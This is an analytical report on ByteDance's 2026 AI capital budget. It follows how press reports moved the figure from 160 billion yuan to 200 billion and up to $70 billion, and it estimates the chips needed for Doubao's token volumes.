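# ByteDance's 2026 AI capital budget: the 160 billion yuan plan and what became of it

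## The December 2025 report and what is needed to read it

ByteDance, the Chinese internet company that owns the video apps TikTok and Douyin, had a preliminary plan to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) on capital assets in 2026, mainly chips and data centres for artificial intelligence. The Financial Times reported the plan on 23 December 2025, citing two people familiar with it. They said ByteDance was investing about 150 billion yuan in 2025 and had set aside 85 billion yuan of the 2026 total for AI processors. ByteDance doesn't publish a budget, so much of the later discussion of its AI spending starts from these three figures.

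In *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*, Zhang and Xing describe the report in detail for the business news site EqualOcean and note that ByteDance did not respond to a request for comment. In *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026*, Shah (2025) wrote for Reuters that the agency could not immediately verify the report. Shah dated it to Monday 22 December, a difference probably due to time zones.

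### The arithmetic

The increase from 150 to 160 billion yuan is small, at 6.7%, and both figures are round. If the sources rounded each to the nearest ten billion, the true change could be anything from zero to about 14%. The figures may also cover different things. Zhang and Xing describe the 160 billion as capital expenditure and the 150 billion as investment in AI infrastructure. If the first includes offices and warehouses and the second does not, planned AI spending rose by less than 6.7%, or not at all. The safer reading is that ByteDance was already spending roughly this much in 2025 and meant to continue.

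The 85 billion yuan processor budget is 53% of the 160 billion yuan total, which leaves 75 billion yuan for everything else. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) reports that more than half of the money would go to advanced semiconductors, while Invezz's *TikTok owner plans $23B investment in AI capex to keep pace* (2025) reports around half. Half would be 80 billion yuan, less than the budget for AI processors alone, so "around half" is presumably a loose rounding.

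The American Bazaar, citing the South China Morning Post, also reports a figure of 85 billion yuan, but as roughly what ByteDance spent on Nvidia chips in 2025, with a possible 100 billion to follow in 2026. The Financial Times figure is a budget for 2026 and covers AI processors from any supplier.

The original amounts are in yuan. Shah converted them at 7.0366 yuan to the dollar, which makes the total $22.7 billion and the processor budget about $12.1 billion. Dollar amounts for the same plan differ slightly in articles that use another day's exchange rate.

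### How much support the figure has

Coverage in January 2026 repeated the December report and added little to it. The Financial Times returned to the 85 billion yuan figure in a story about ByteDance's cloud business, which Saifutdinova summarised for the investment site Oninvest, and The Cryptonomist (2026) reported the same figure on 20 January. These articles all trace back to one newspaper, so they do not independently confirm the figure.

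Some retellings also made the claim sound firmer than it was. SiliconANGLE opened by saying that ByteDance had "revealed plans", and *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*, in Hong Kong's The Standard, attributed the 85 billion yuan figure to the company. The more careful accounts attribute the information to anonymous people and include no statement from ByteDance.

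Two later reports come closer to independent support. Mo, Potkin and Pan (2026), in *Exclusive-ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say*, cited one source when they reported for Reuters in February that ByteDance planned to spend over 160 billion yuan on "AI-related procurement" that year, more than half of it on Nvidia chips and a processor of its own design. A ByteDance spokesperson called the information about the chip project inaccurate, without elaborating, and did not address the budget.

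In March the Chinese business magazine Caixin put the figure at nearly 160 billion yuan. According to the machine-generated digest attached to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026), over half would go to chips, 20 billion yuan to upgrading language models and their applications, and 5 billion yuan to recruiting AI specialists and funding research. Recruitment and much of the work of improving a model are not normally capital expenditure. Caixin's total therefore seems to be an overall AI budget, whereas the Financial Times described spending on physical assets and Reuters described purchases.

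The agreement on a number near 160 billion yuan makes it likely that people inside ByteDance were working with such a figure. What the figure included is much less clear. If it included 25 billion yuan for models and staff, that much less would be left for equipment.

### ByteDance and its unpublished accounts

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo led the team that founded ByteDance in 2012. Its first major product was Toutiao, a Chinese news app that uses an algorithm to pick articles for each reader. ByteDance launched Douyin, a short-video app for the Chinese market, in September 2016 and TikTok, its counterpart for the rest of the world, in 2017. It lists more than a dozen other products, including the video editor CapCut, the online shop inside TikTok and the workplace software Lark, called Feishu in China. The company says it has over 150,000 employees in nearly 120 cities.

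Three parts of the company matter most for the AI budget. Doubao is its AI assistant in China, and ByteDance also uses the name for many of its models. Seed, set up in 2023, is the research team that develops the models. Volcano Engine is the cloud business, which sells other companies computing power and access to models.

ByteDance is a private company whose shares do not trade on any stock exchange. Its outside investors include General Atlantic, KKR, Sequoia Capital, Susquehanna International Group and SoftBank's Vision Fund. One investor told the Financial Times that private ownership gave ByteDance an advantage over Alibaba and Tencent because it was freer to invest aggressively and plan for the long term. The investor has an interest in saying so, but the argument has some merit, because a listed company that doubles its spending has to explain the effect on profit publicly to its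 shareholders every quarter.

That freedom also makes the budget hard for outsiders to check. Alibaba and Tencent regularly publish accounts with a line for capital expenditure, so a leaked forecast for either company can be compared with a reported figure within months. Jiang writes in *TikTok owner ByteDance’s overseas sales jump in 2024 despite US hurdles* that ByteDance "does not publicly disclose its financial performance". Even the 150 billion yuan figure for 2025, the base for the comparison, comes from the same anonymous people as the plan for 2026.

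Unverified figures for ByteDance's 2025 profit differ widely. On 19 December 2025, Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) reported that the company was heading for a record year, citing people familiar with the matter. Some months later, The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending* relayed mainland Chinese reports that that year's net profit had fallen by more than 70%. Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, replied that the lower figure followed International Financial Reporting Standards and reflected changes in the cost of preferred shares and options as well as new investment. Without those items, Li said, revenue and profit had grown.

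Both accounts could be true. Under those standards, a private company may have to book a loss when its preferred shares, the class that venture investors usually hold, rise in value, even though no cash leaves the business. Without published financial statements, analysts can't reconcile the two figures and have only anonymous sources and an executive's post to rely on.

### What "preliminary" means

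In a large company, a capital budget usually goes through several stages. Divisions estimate how much computing they will need, and the finance department turns the estimates into a sum. Senior managers or the board then approve a ceiling. Purchasing staff place orders against it, and the company records the spending when suppliers deliver. A preliminary budget comes near the start of this process, so it shows what managers expected to ask for or approve and is not binding. The final amount can change even after approval, since a late delivery may push spending into the following year.

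investingLive (2025) described the ByteDance budget as "preliminary and subject to change", and in this case there was an obvious reason for it to change. The largest item was chips that ByteDance might not be able to buy. The sources told the Financial Times that capital expenditure could go up significantly if the company gained unrestricted access to the H200, an Nvidia chip that Washington had just agreed to let into China. They described a first test order of 20,000 units at about $20,000 each. That comes to $400 million, or roughly 3% of the processor budget, so the order itself would have settled very little about where the rest of the money would go.

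The plan changed. By May 2026, The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* was relaying a figure of over 200 billion yuan, and Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing more than twice that amount.

### Capital expenditure, running costs and leases

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as servers and buildings. Operating expenses are running costs, such as electricity, salaries and rent.

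Suppose a company buys servers for 100 million yuan and expects them to last five years. It records 100 million yuan of capex in the first year and none afterwards. In calculating profit, it spreads the cost over the servers' life, deducting 20 million yuan a year. This yearly charge is called depreciation. If the company instead rents the same servers for 25 million yuan a year, it pays more over the five years, 125 million yuan in all, but its capex may be zero.

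ByteDance both buys and rents computing capacity. Zhang and Xing report that it spends billions of dollars leasing data centres outside China, where it can legally use Nvidia's most advanced hardware to train models and serve foreign customers. They add that companies typically book such arrangements as operating expenses, but international accounting standards put most leases of more than a year on the balance sheet, and the treatment depends on whether the customer controls particular equipment or just buys a service. Still, the 160 billion yuan probably leaves out most of the rented capacity, so ByteDance's total spending on AI computing was probably larger than its capex budget.

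Capex can therefore change even if the company uses the same amount of computing. It falls if ByteDance cancels a purchase in China and rents the same number of chips in Malaysia, and it jumps if ByteDance buys a data centre it used to rent.

### Accelerators, training, inference and tokens

The 85 billion yuan was for accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model like the one behind Doubao is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and using it mostly means multiplying and adding long tables of them. A central processor (CPU), which runs a laptop or coordinates a server, handles varied tasks a few at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs, short for graphics processing units, because the design was first used to draw images for video games.

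Companies use accelerators for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly comparing its predictions with enormous amounts of real text, images or video and slightly adjusting its parameters. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips have to exchange results constantly, so training favours the strongest hardware in a single place. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Each request is small and largely separate from the others, so a company can spread the work over many sites and, up to a point, over weaker chips.

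Training costs depend on how ambitious managers decide to make the next model. Inference costs grow with use, so a popular free assistant can run up a very large bill. The Financial Times report did not separate training spending from inference spending.

AI use is usually measured in tokens, the units of text or other data that a model reads or writes. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Cloud companies set their prices per million tokens, and analysts compare companies by tokens per day. According to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Invezz, ByteDance's daily usage passed 30 trillion tokens (nearly 350 million a second) in October 2025, compared with 43 trillion for Google.

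Token counts are only a rough guide to how many chips a company needs, and two companies with equal counts can have very different hardware bills. A small model may do a tenth as much arithmetic per token as a large one, and reading a long document takes less time per token than writing an answer.

### Two governments and one purchase

A Chinese company that wants to buy a leading foreign accelerator for a data centre in China needs an export licence from the US government and permission from the Chinese government to make the purchase.

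The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US controls. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, meaning how many bits of memory each number takes up. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and on many chips halving the length doubles the speed. Multiplying speed by length cancels this out, so a manufacturer cannot change a chip's score just by quoting its speed at a different precision.

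The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it manages about half as many operations, and the answer is the same. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. The rules disregard it.)

Under the rules that BIS issued in October 2023, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Some chips below that threshold also need one because their performance is high relative to their area. The H200's TPP is more than three times the threshold. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip for Chinese customers, to have a TPP of about 2,400. But TPP measures only arithmetic performance, and the H20 kept fast memory, which matters a great deal for inference. In April 2025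 the US government required licences for the H20 too.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, but buyers also needed the Chinese government's permission. SiliconANGLE noted that when the Financial Times published its report, the Chinese government had not yet allowed any company to buy the chip, because it wanted to protect China's young chip industry.

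ByteDance had already met this second obstacle. It bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, according to three people with direct knowledge of its purchases whom Liu cites in *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*. ByteDance stockpiled the chips because it feared Washington would cut off supply, and then Chinese regulators restricted its use of them.

The two governments want different things, so a concession from one does not make the other more likely to agree. Washington uses its controls to limit how much advanced computing China has. Beijing wants China to have more, but it also wants Chinese companies to buy from Chinese suppliers, which is harder when Washington allows sales of a better chip.

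With both permissions, ByteDance could spend the 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and perhaps go over budget. Without them, it could buy accelerators from Chinese designers such as Huawei and Cambricon, which would keep the spending in capex, or rent more Nvidia capacity abroad, which would move most of the spending out of capex. It could also leave part of the money unspent.

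## How the 2026 figure changed during the year

Reports in February and March 2026 still put ByteDance's plan at about 160 billion yuan. The first reported change came on 9 May, when the South China Morning Post published *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter said ByteDance had raised its planned capital expenditure for the year to more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. They measured the increase of at least 25% from a preliminary plan of late 2025 for 160 billion yuan, evidently the budget that the Financial Times had described in December.

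One of the two sources attributed the increase to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and to the rising cost of memory chips, but did not say how much each contributed. Higher memory prices mean that part of the extra 40 billion yuan buys no extra equipment, so planned computing capacity probably grew by less than the budget did.

In December, the Financial Times's sources had said that spending could rise significantly if ByteDance gained unrestricted access to Nvidia's H200. The plan grew even though ByteDance still lacked that access in May. Feng noted that Beijing had still not allowed Chinese companies to import the chip, and reported that ByteDance was giving domestic chips a larger share of the budget.

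### The $70 billion under discussion

On 27 May, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ByteDance was discussing spending as much as $70 billion in 2026 on data centres and other AI infrastructure, more than double what it spent in 2025. The company aimed to lead the Chinese AI market and challenge the top US companies abroad. At that day's exchange rate, $70 billion was about 474 billion yuan, roughly three times the December plan and more than twice the figure Feng had reported earlier that month.

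Bloomberg also gave a range in yuan. According to Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* (2026), ByteDance could spend 400 to 500 billion yuan, or $59 billion to $74 billion, and a Chinese summary on DoNews' *字节跳动* page gives the same yuan range. The $70 billion figure may be the top of this range, either rounded or converted at an older exchange rate of about 7.14 yuan to the dollar.

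Some retellings changed the claim. Asia Tech Review wrote that ByteDance had "committed" to spending more than $70 billion, but that figure was an upper limit under discussion. Simonetta, writing in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, spread the $70 billion over 2026 and 2027. This is probably a mistake, because Bloomberg wrote "this year" and its sources mentioned a separate, larger amount for 2027. Simonetta's version would, however, reconcile the two May reports, since $35 billion a year is about 237 billion yuan, which fits "more than 200 billion".

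Feng's figure and Bloomberg's do not strictly contradict each other, because "more than 200 billion yuan" sets a minimum and "as much as $70 billion" sets a maximum. The sources may also have been describing different stages, with one budget in force and a bigger one under discussion. *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, an unsigned market summary on the investment site Rallies, adds that the figures were preliminary and that ByteDance would review them every quarter. If so, managers had at least two more chances to change the number before the end of the year.

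The higher figure, 474 billion yuan, would also have been hard to reach by the end of the year. If ByteDance had been spending evenly towards 200 billion yuan, it would have spent about 83 billion by the end of May. It would then have had to spend about 56 billion a month, more than three times its earlier pace, and suppliers would have had to deliver that much equipment in time.

### Reports from June to December

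The $70 billion was still only a possibility in late summer. On 19 August, 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story about a ByteDance loan, described the company as considering the increase. On 3 September, *字节跳动将获得约296亿美元银团贷款* (2026), from the business news service Yicai (第一财经), used much the same words. ByteDance declined to comment to Bloomberg and had not responded to Yicai by publication.

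The repetition may only mean that nobody had obtained a newer figure. Both articles were about the loan, and reporters often reuse a background sentence from one story in the next, so it doesn't show that managers were still undecided with four months of the year left.

By November the wording had changed again. IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026), another Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, called spending of up to $70 billion a core part of ByteDance's plan to regain its lead in AI, without giving a year for the spending. It also reports that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's co-founder, told AI staff that matching companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would take until at least 2029 or 2030. The article was probably shortening the May report, but because it includes that timetable, a reader could easily take the $70 billion for a multi-year total.

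No outlet appears to have published a final 2026 budget, or a total for what ByteDance had spent by early December. The closest evidence is in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Three people with knowledge of the results said net profit for the first half of 2026 fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion, while revenue rose around 30%, as the company invested more in AI.

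This supports the direction of the May reports but is weak evidence of the amount, because capital expenditure reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation. If ByteDance had bought an extra 100 billion yuan of servers on 1 January and depreciated them over five years, first-half profit before tax would have been 10 billion yuan lower, or about $1.5 billion. The reported fall was about $2 billion at most, and many other costs and revenues changed in the same months, so it is impossible to tell from the profit figure whether ByteDance was on course to spend 200 billion yuan or 470 billion.

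### The figures in yuan and dollars

The yuan rose against the dollar throughout this period, so the table converts each figure at a rate from about the time of the report. The December rate is the one Reuters used. The 11 May rate comes from Zhang's *ByteDance (字节跳动) Raises 2026 AI Infrastructure Budget to 200 Billion RMB* (2026), which put 200 billion yuan at $29.4 billion, and the late May rate comes from Asia Tech Review's range. The September rate comes from the yuan value of the loan in *字节跳动获得296亿美元贷款* (2026), on Caixin's Chinese site, 财新网, and the November rate comes from IT之家's conversion of the $70 billion.

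| Date and source | Status of the figure | Yuan | Dollars | Yuan per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2025, Financial Times | Investment in 2025 | about 150 billion | $21.3 billion | 7.04 |
| 23 December 2025, Financial Times | Preliminary plan for 2026 | about 160 billion | $22.7 billion | 7.04 |
| 9 May 2026, Feng | Raised plan for 2026 | more than 200 billion | more than $29.4 billion | 6.80 |
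| 27 May 2026, Bloomberg | Under discussion for 2026 | up to 474 billion | up to $70 billion | 6.77 |
| 28 May 2026, Asia Tech Review | Range for 2026 | 400–500 billion | $59–74 billion | 6.77 |
| 28 May 2026, Asia Tech Review | Spending in 2025 | about 169 billion | about $25 billion | 6.77 |
| 28 May 2026, Asia Tech Review | Possible for 2027 | up to 677 billion | up to $100 billion | 6.77 |
| 3 September 2026, 第一财经 | Under consideration for 2026 | up to 470 billion | up to $70 billion | 6.71 |
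| 11 November 2026, IT之家 | Part of the AI plan, no year given | up to 468 billion | up to $70 billion | 6.69 |

The yuan gained about 5% against the dollar between December and November, so the original 160 billion yuan, worth $22.7 billion when the Financial Times reported it, would have been worth $23.9 billion in November. The increase to 200 billion yuan was 25% in yuan but about 29% in dollars. The $70 billion would have been 493 billion yuan at the December rate but was 468 billion in November.

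Yuan figures are better for tracking ByteDance's plans, because the sources for both the December plan and the 9 May revision gave amounts in yuan. Dollar figures are more useful for comparing ByteDance with US companies or estimating how many Nvidia chips a budget could buy.

### What the figures cover

None of the reports defines its figure closely enough to prove that they all measure the same thing. Feng calls the December plan AI capital expenditure but calls the new figure only planned capital expenditure. If the new figure also includes offices and warehouses, the increase in AI spending was below 25%. Zhang treats both as budgets for AI infrastructure, which may be correct or may simplify Feng's report. Mistakenly counting non-AI spending could matter for the increase from 160 to 200 billion yuan. It is unlikely to explain the increase to 470 billion, because more than 200 billion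 yuan would have to be unrelated to AI.

It matters more whether the figures cover China alone or the whole world. The Decoder mentions two foreign projects alongside the 200 billion yuan budget, a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. The Thai project alone equals about 85% of the 200 billion yuan, so ByteDance can't have meant to pay for all of it from that budget in one year while also buying chips for China. Either the Thai spending is spread over several years or some of it falls outside the figure.

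Bloomberg's sources spoke of challenging US companies abroad, which suggests their figure was a worldwide total. If Feng's sources were describing a budget for China only, that would explain some of the roughly $40 billion jump between the two reports, but probably not all of it. The Thai and Finnish projects would account for only $26 billion even if ByteDance booked the full amount in 2026.

It is also unclear whether the $70 billion includes leased capacity. Feng and Bloomberg both describe capital spending, which normally excludes most rented computing, but companies don't always budget for the two separately. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of 2 December, describes 2027 budgets for "Nvidia chips and computing services" together, and in Tencent's case a single budget for renting and buying. If ByteDance's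 managers also use a combined figure, a source may call it capital expenditure even though it includes rented computing. The $70 billion could then be larger than the capex that eventually appears in ByteDance's accounts.

### How much ByteDance spent in 2025

The December and May reports also start from different amounts for 2025. The Financial Times gave about 150 billion yuan. Asia Tech Review and the Rallies summary, both drawing on Bloomberg, give $25 billion. That is 169 billion yuan at the late-May exchange rate and 176 billion at the December rate, or 13% to 17% more than the Financial Times figure.

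Timing may explain part of the difference. The Financial Times published before the year ended, so its figure included an estimate for the last days or weeks, while Bloomberg's sources spoke five months later and could have seen the final accounts. Rounding may also contribute, because if the sources rounded to the nearest $5 billion, the true figure could be as low as $22.5 billion, or about 152 billion yuan at the May rate. The figures may also differ in scope, since the 150 billion yuan may cover only AI infrastructure, whereas the Rallies summary describes the $25 billion as capex.

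Bloomberg's phrase "more than double last year's" fits a 2025 base of either $25 billion or 150 billion yuan. The range of $59 billion to $74 billion is 2.4 to 3 times the dollar base, and $70 billion is 2.8 times. The range of 400 to 500 billion yuan is 2.7 to 3.3 times the yuan base. Bloomberg may have chosen "more than double" because it holds even at the bottom of the range. Applied to $70 billion, the phrase implies only that ByteDance spent less than $35 billion in 2025.

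A reasonable range for 2025 is 150 to 175 billion yuan. Growth calculations are more reliable when both years come from the same report, because the scope is more likely to match. Dividing Bloomberg's $70 billion by the Financial Times's 2025 figure, converted at the December rate, gives a ratio of 3.3 instead of 2.8, and some of the difference comes only from mixing sources.

### Plan, discussion and outlay

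The best-supported figure for ByteDance's 2026 plan is more than 200 billion yuan. Feng's two sources described it as the plan and tied it to an earlier figure close to those Reuters and Caixin had reported. No later report has replaced it with another approved or planned amount. The support is still thin, because Zhang and The Decoder both repeat Feng's article without adding sources.

The $70 billion figure also comes from a single news organisation, whose sources described it as the most ByteDance might spend. Companies often work out what a very large budget would require and then approve a smaller one. Until someone reports a decision, it is safer to treat the figure as a sign of how ambitious ByteDance's managers were in May than as a forecast for 2026.

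Actual spending can differ even from an approved plan. The 25% increase in May compares two plans, while the claim that spending would nearly triple compares a possible maximum for 2026 with actual spending in 2025. That claim exaggerates the growth in spending unless ByteDance reached the maximum, which seems unlikely given the delivery problem and the lack of any reported decision. Spending above the original 160 billion yuan seems likely, given higher memory prices and the rise in AI investment during the first half, but there is no good basis for a more exact estimate.

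### The budget for 2027

The only total reported for 2027 is the $100 billion that Bloomberg's sources mentioned in May. 鞭牛士, relaying the report in August, said ByteDance had discussed spending that amount if the economy and the business environment stayed favourable. At the November exchange rate, $100 billion is about 670 billion yuan, more than four times the original plan for 2026.

In November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. AsiaOne reported that by 2 December ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. They had not decided how much to move because they did not yet know how strictly Washington would enforce the rules.

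The article gives no total for ByteDance. Three of its sources expected overall AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had told investors on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity, along with its capital expenditure. ByteDance could still be an exception, but it faces the same shortage of domestic chips. Spending of $100 billion in 2027 now looks much less likely than it did in May.

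ByteDance's capex could still rise while its total AI spending falls, if the company stops renting Nvidia computing in Southeast Asia and instead buys Huawei or Cambricon chips for its own data centres.

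## Doubao and the demand for computing

An extra viewer costs Douyin very little, because ByteDance has already paid for most of the servers and network the app needs. By contrast, 黄青春 (2026) points out in *字节开始跟你算账了*, on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that every question to Doubao takes time on an accelerator, so costs rise when people use the assistant more often or give it harder tasks. The article goes a little too far in ruling out economies of scale, since a chip works more efficiently when it handles many requests together, but costs still rise with use. ByteDance also needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day and has to order them well in advance, so its budget depends heavily on how much use its managers expect.

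### Monthly and daily users

Sacra's *Doubao Fuels ByteDance AI Buildout*, a note from an investment research firm, gives Doubao about 157 million monthly users (people who open the app at least once in a month) for August 2025, but doesn't say who counted them. QuestMobile, a Chinese company that measures app use, counted 345 million in March 2026 and 382 million in June. *豆包收费背后* (路, 2026) describes the June figure as a record, up 172.1% from a year earlier. That implies about 140 million users in June 2025, which fits well with Sacra's figure for August. According to 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026), Doubao had more than twice as many monthly users as Alibaba's Qwen, the next AI app on QuestMobile's list.

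*AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reports that a second measurement company, Xsignal, put the figure for the same month at 528 million. Xsignal counts visitors to Doubao's website as well as users of the app, so comparing its figure with the 157 million of August 2025 will overstate the growth.

Figures for Doubao's daily users come mostly from unnamed insiders. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025) cites people familiar with ByteDance's internal data. The Chinese business outlet LatePost later reported over 200 million daily users in the first half of 2026, according to *豆包傳每日收入不足百萬 重心轉企業服務* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

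| Period | Monthly users | Daily users | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | about 157 million | – | unknown (relayed by Sacra) |
| December 2025 | – | over 100 million | people familiar with internal data |
| March 2026 | 345 million | peak over 150 million | QuestMobile |
| June 2026 | 382 million | – | QuestMobile, app only |
| June 2026 | 528 million | – | Xsignal, app and website |
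| First half of 2026 | – | over 200 million | LatePost |

### Daily tokens

Monthly users rose about 2.4-fold between August 2025 and June 2026, and token use rose much faster. KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025) quotes Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, as saying that the Doubao models processed over 30 trillion tokens a day in September 2025, up from 12.7 trillion in March 2025. Daily use passed 50 trillion tokens in December. Volcano Engine announced over 120 trillion for March 2026, according to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026), and over 180 trillion for June, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). The June figure appears to be the latest that ByteDance has published.

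Tan said in June that growth showed no sign of slowing. That was fair in absolute terms, since the daily count rose by 60 to 70 trillion in the first quarter and by about 60 trillion in the second, but quarterly percentage growth fell from at least 100% to 50%. Volcano Engine announces these totals as round thresholds, often at its own product events, so small differences between quarters mean little.

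The total covers the Doubao assistant, features that use the models inside ByteDance's other apps, the company's internal tools and Volcano Engine's customers. ByteDance does not publish a split, but the outside customers' share can be roughly estimated for 2025. 证券时报 reported that AI models on China's public clouds processed 1,944 trillion tokens that year, 49.5% of them on Volcano Engine. That comes to 962 trillion tokens, or 2.6 trillion a day, while the Doubao models were processing between about 10 and 50 trillion a day. If the public-cloud figure counts only outside customers, as seems likely, they accounted for perhaps a tenth of the total.

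Outside customers' share in 2026 is harder to estimate. In March LatePost put Volcano Engine's daily count at over 100 trillion tokens, which CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) describes as cloud-based calls. ByteDance's own products probably also reach the models through Volcano Engine, in which case LatePost was describing nearly the same total as the company. It is less likely that outside customers had taken over most of the traffic in a few months. By June, more than 200 companies were each using over a trillion tokens a year through Volcano Engine. If each used only a trillion, 200 companies would use barely more in a year than Doubao's total for one day, so only customers far above that threshold would make much difference to the share.

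Ordinary chat can't account for most of the tokens either. Dividing 180 trillion by 200 million daily users gives 900,000 tokens per person per day, roughly the length of several novels. Even if the model reprocesses the earlier conversation before each reply, someone who asks a few questions will use only a small fraction of that. Most of the tokens must therefore come from other uses, such as agents, long documents and automated work at ByteDance and its customers.

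### From tokens to accelerators

A token count becomes a number of chips with a simple formula:

accelerators needed = tokens per day ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 86,400 × utilisation)

ByteDance publishes neither its throughput nor its utilisation, the share of available chip time that goes to serving requests. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published both for its service in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). Over 24 hours its models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips. That is about 4,950 tokens read or written per second per chip. The H800 is an older export model that matches the H200 in arithmetic speed but has less memory. DeepSeek needed 2,224 chips at the busiest time, so a company that bought enough for the peak and left the spare ones idle would have a utilisation of 82%.

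At that rate, one chip processes 4,950 × 86,400 × 0.82, or about 350 million, tokens a day, so 180 trillion tokens a day need about 510,000 chips. This estimate depends heavily on throughput. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. A much smaller model could process 15,000 tokens a second, while a larger model or a weaker chip might process only 2,000. Both rates are assumptions meant to show the range.

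| Tokens per day | At 2,000 per second | At 4,950 per second | At 15,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trillion (December 2025) | 350,000 chips | 140,000 chips | 47,000 chips |
| 120 trillion (March 2026) | 850,000 chips | 340,000 chips | 110,000 chips |
| 180 trillion (June 2026) | 1,270,000 chips | 510,000 chips | 170,000 chips |

The 85 billion yuan that the December plan set aside for processors would buy about 600,000 H200s at the $20,000 each reported by the Financial Times. The middle column implies that ByteDance needed 370,000 more chips of this class within six months, when it could not import the H200. It probably did not find that many. Either its average model is smaller than DeepSeek's or its engineers got more work out of each chip during the period, and either would move the true figure towards the right-hand column.

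黄青春 puts the computing bill for 180 trillion tokens at 130 to 240 million yuan a day. At $2 an hour per chip, the rent that DeepSeek assumed for its own service, that would pay for roughly 400,000 to 740,000 chips. This range agrees with the middle column, but the agreement is only weak support because both calculations rest on assumed prices. LatePost's estimate for Doubao is much lower, at tens of millions of yuan a day, partly because it covers only the consumer app. 黄青春 attributes to the app the cost of all 180 trillion tokens, including those that outside companies use and pay for.

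The demand for computing also depends on the mix of tokens. A model can read all the tokens of a question at the same time, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. It writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each one. By DeepSeek's figures, a chip read about 9,200 tokens a second but wrote only about 1,850. More than half of DeepSeek's input was cached, meaning that the model had processed the text before and the company had stored the intermediate results. Reusing those results takes storage but very little arithmetic.

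Volcano Engine's prices for Doubao 2.1 Pro, its main model since June, follow the same pattern. A million input tokens cost 6 yuan, or 1.2 yuan if cached, and a million output tokens cost 30 yuan. If a growing share of the 180 trillion tokens comes from the cache, the token count can rise much faster than the number of chips.

### Video

Seedance, ByteDance's video generator, needs far more computing per request than chat. Volcano Engine counts a 15-second clip as about 308,880 tokens and charges 46 yuan per million tokens, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026). At that rate, one clip costs about 14 yuan. A short chat with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about 0.02 yuan at Doubao 2.1 Pro's price.

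One Seedance clip costs about as much in computing as a day of text chat for a hundred people. LatePost's figures give Seedance a gross margin of about 70%, so a 14-yuan clip would cost about 4 yuan to make. LatePost puts the cost of a typical user's text chat at a few fen (hundredths of a yuan) a day.

Generating video takes a lot of computing. Most video generators start from random noise and refine the whole clip in many passes, processing all of its tokens each time. In each pass, the model also compares parts of the clip with one another so that a face or a room stays the same from frame to frame. If it compares every token with every other, doubling the length of the clip quadruples the number of comparisons. Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance released on 31 July, raised the maximum length to 30 seconds.

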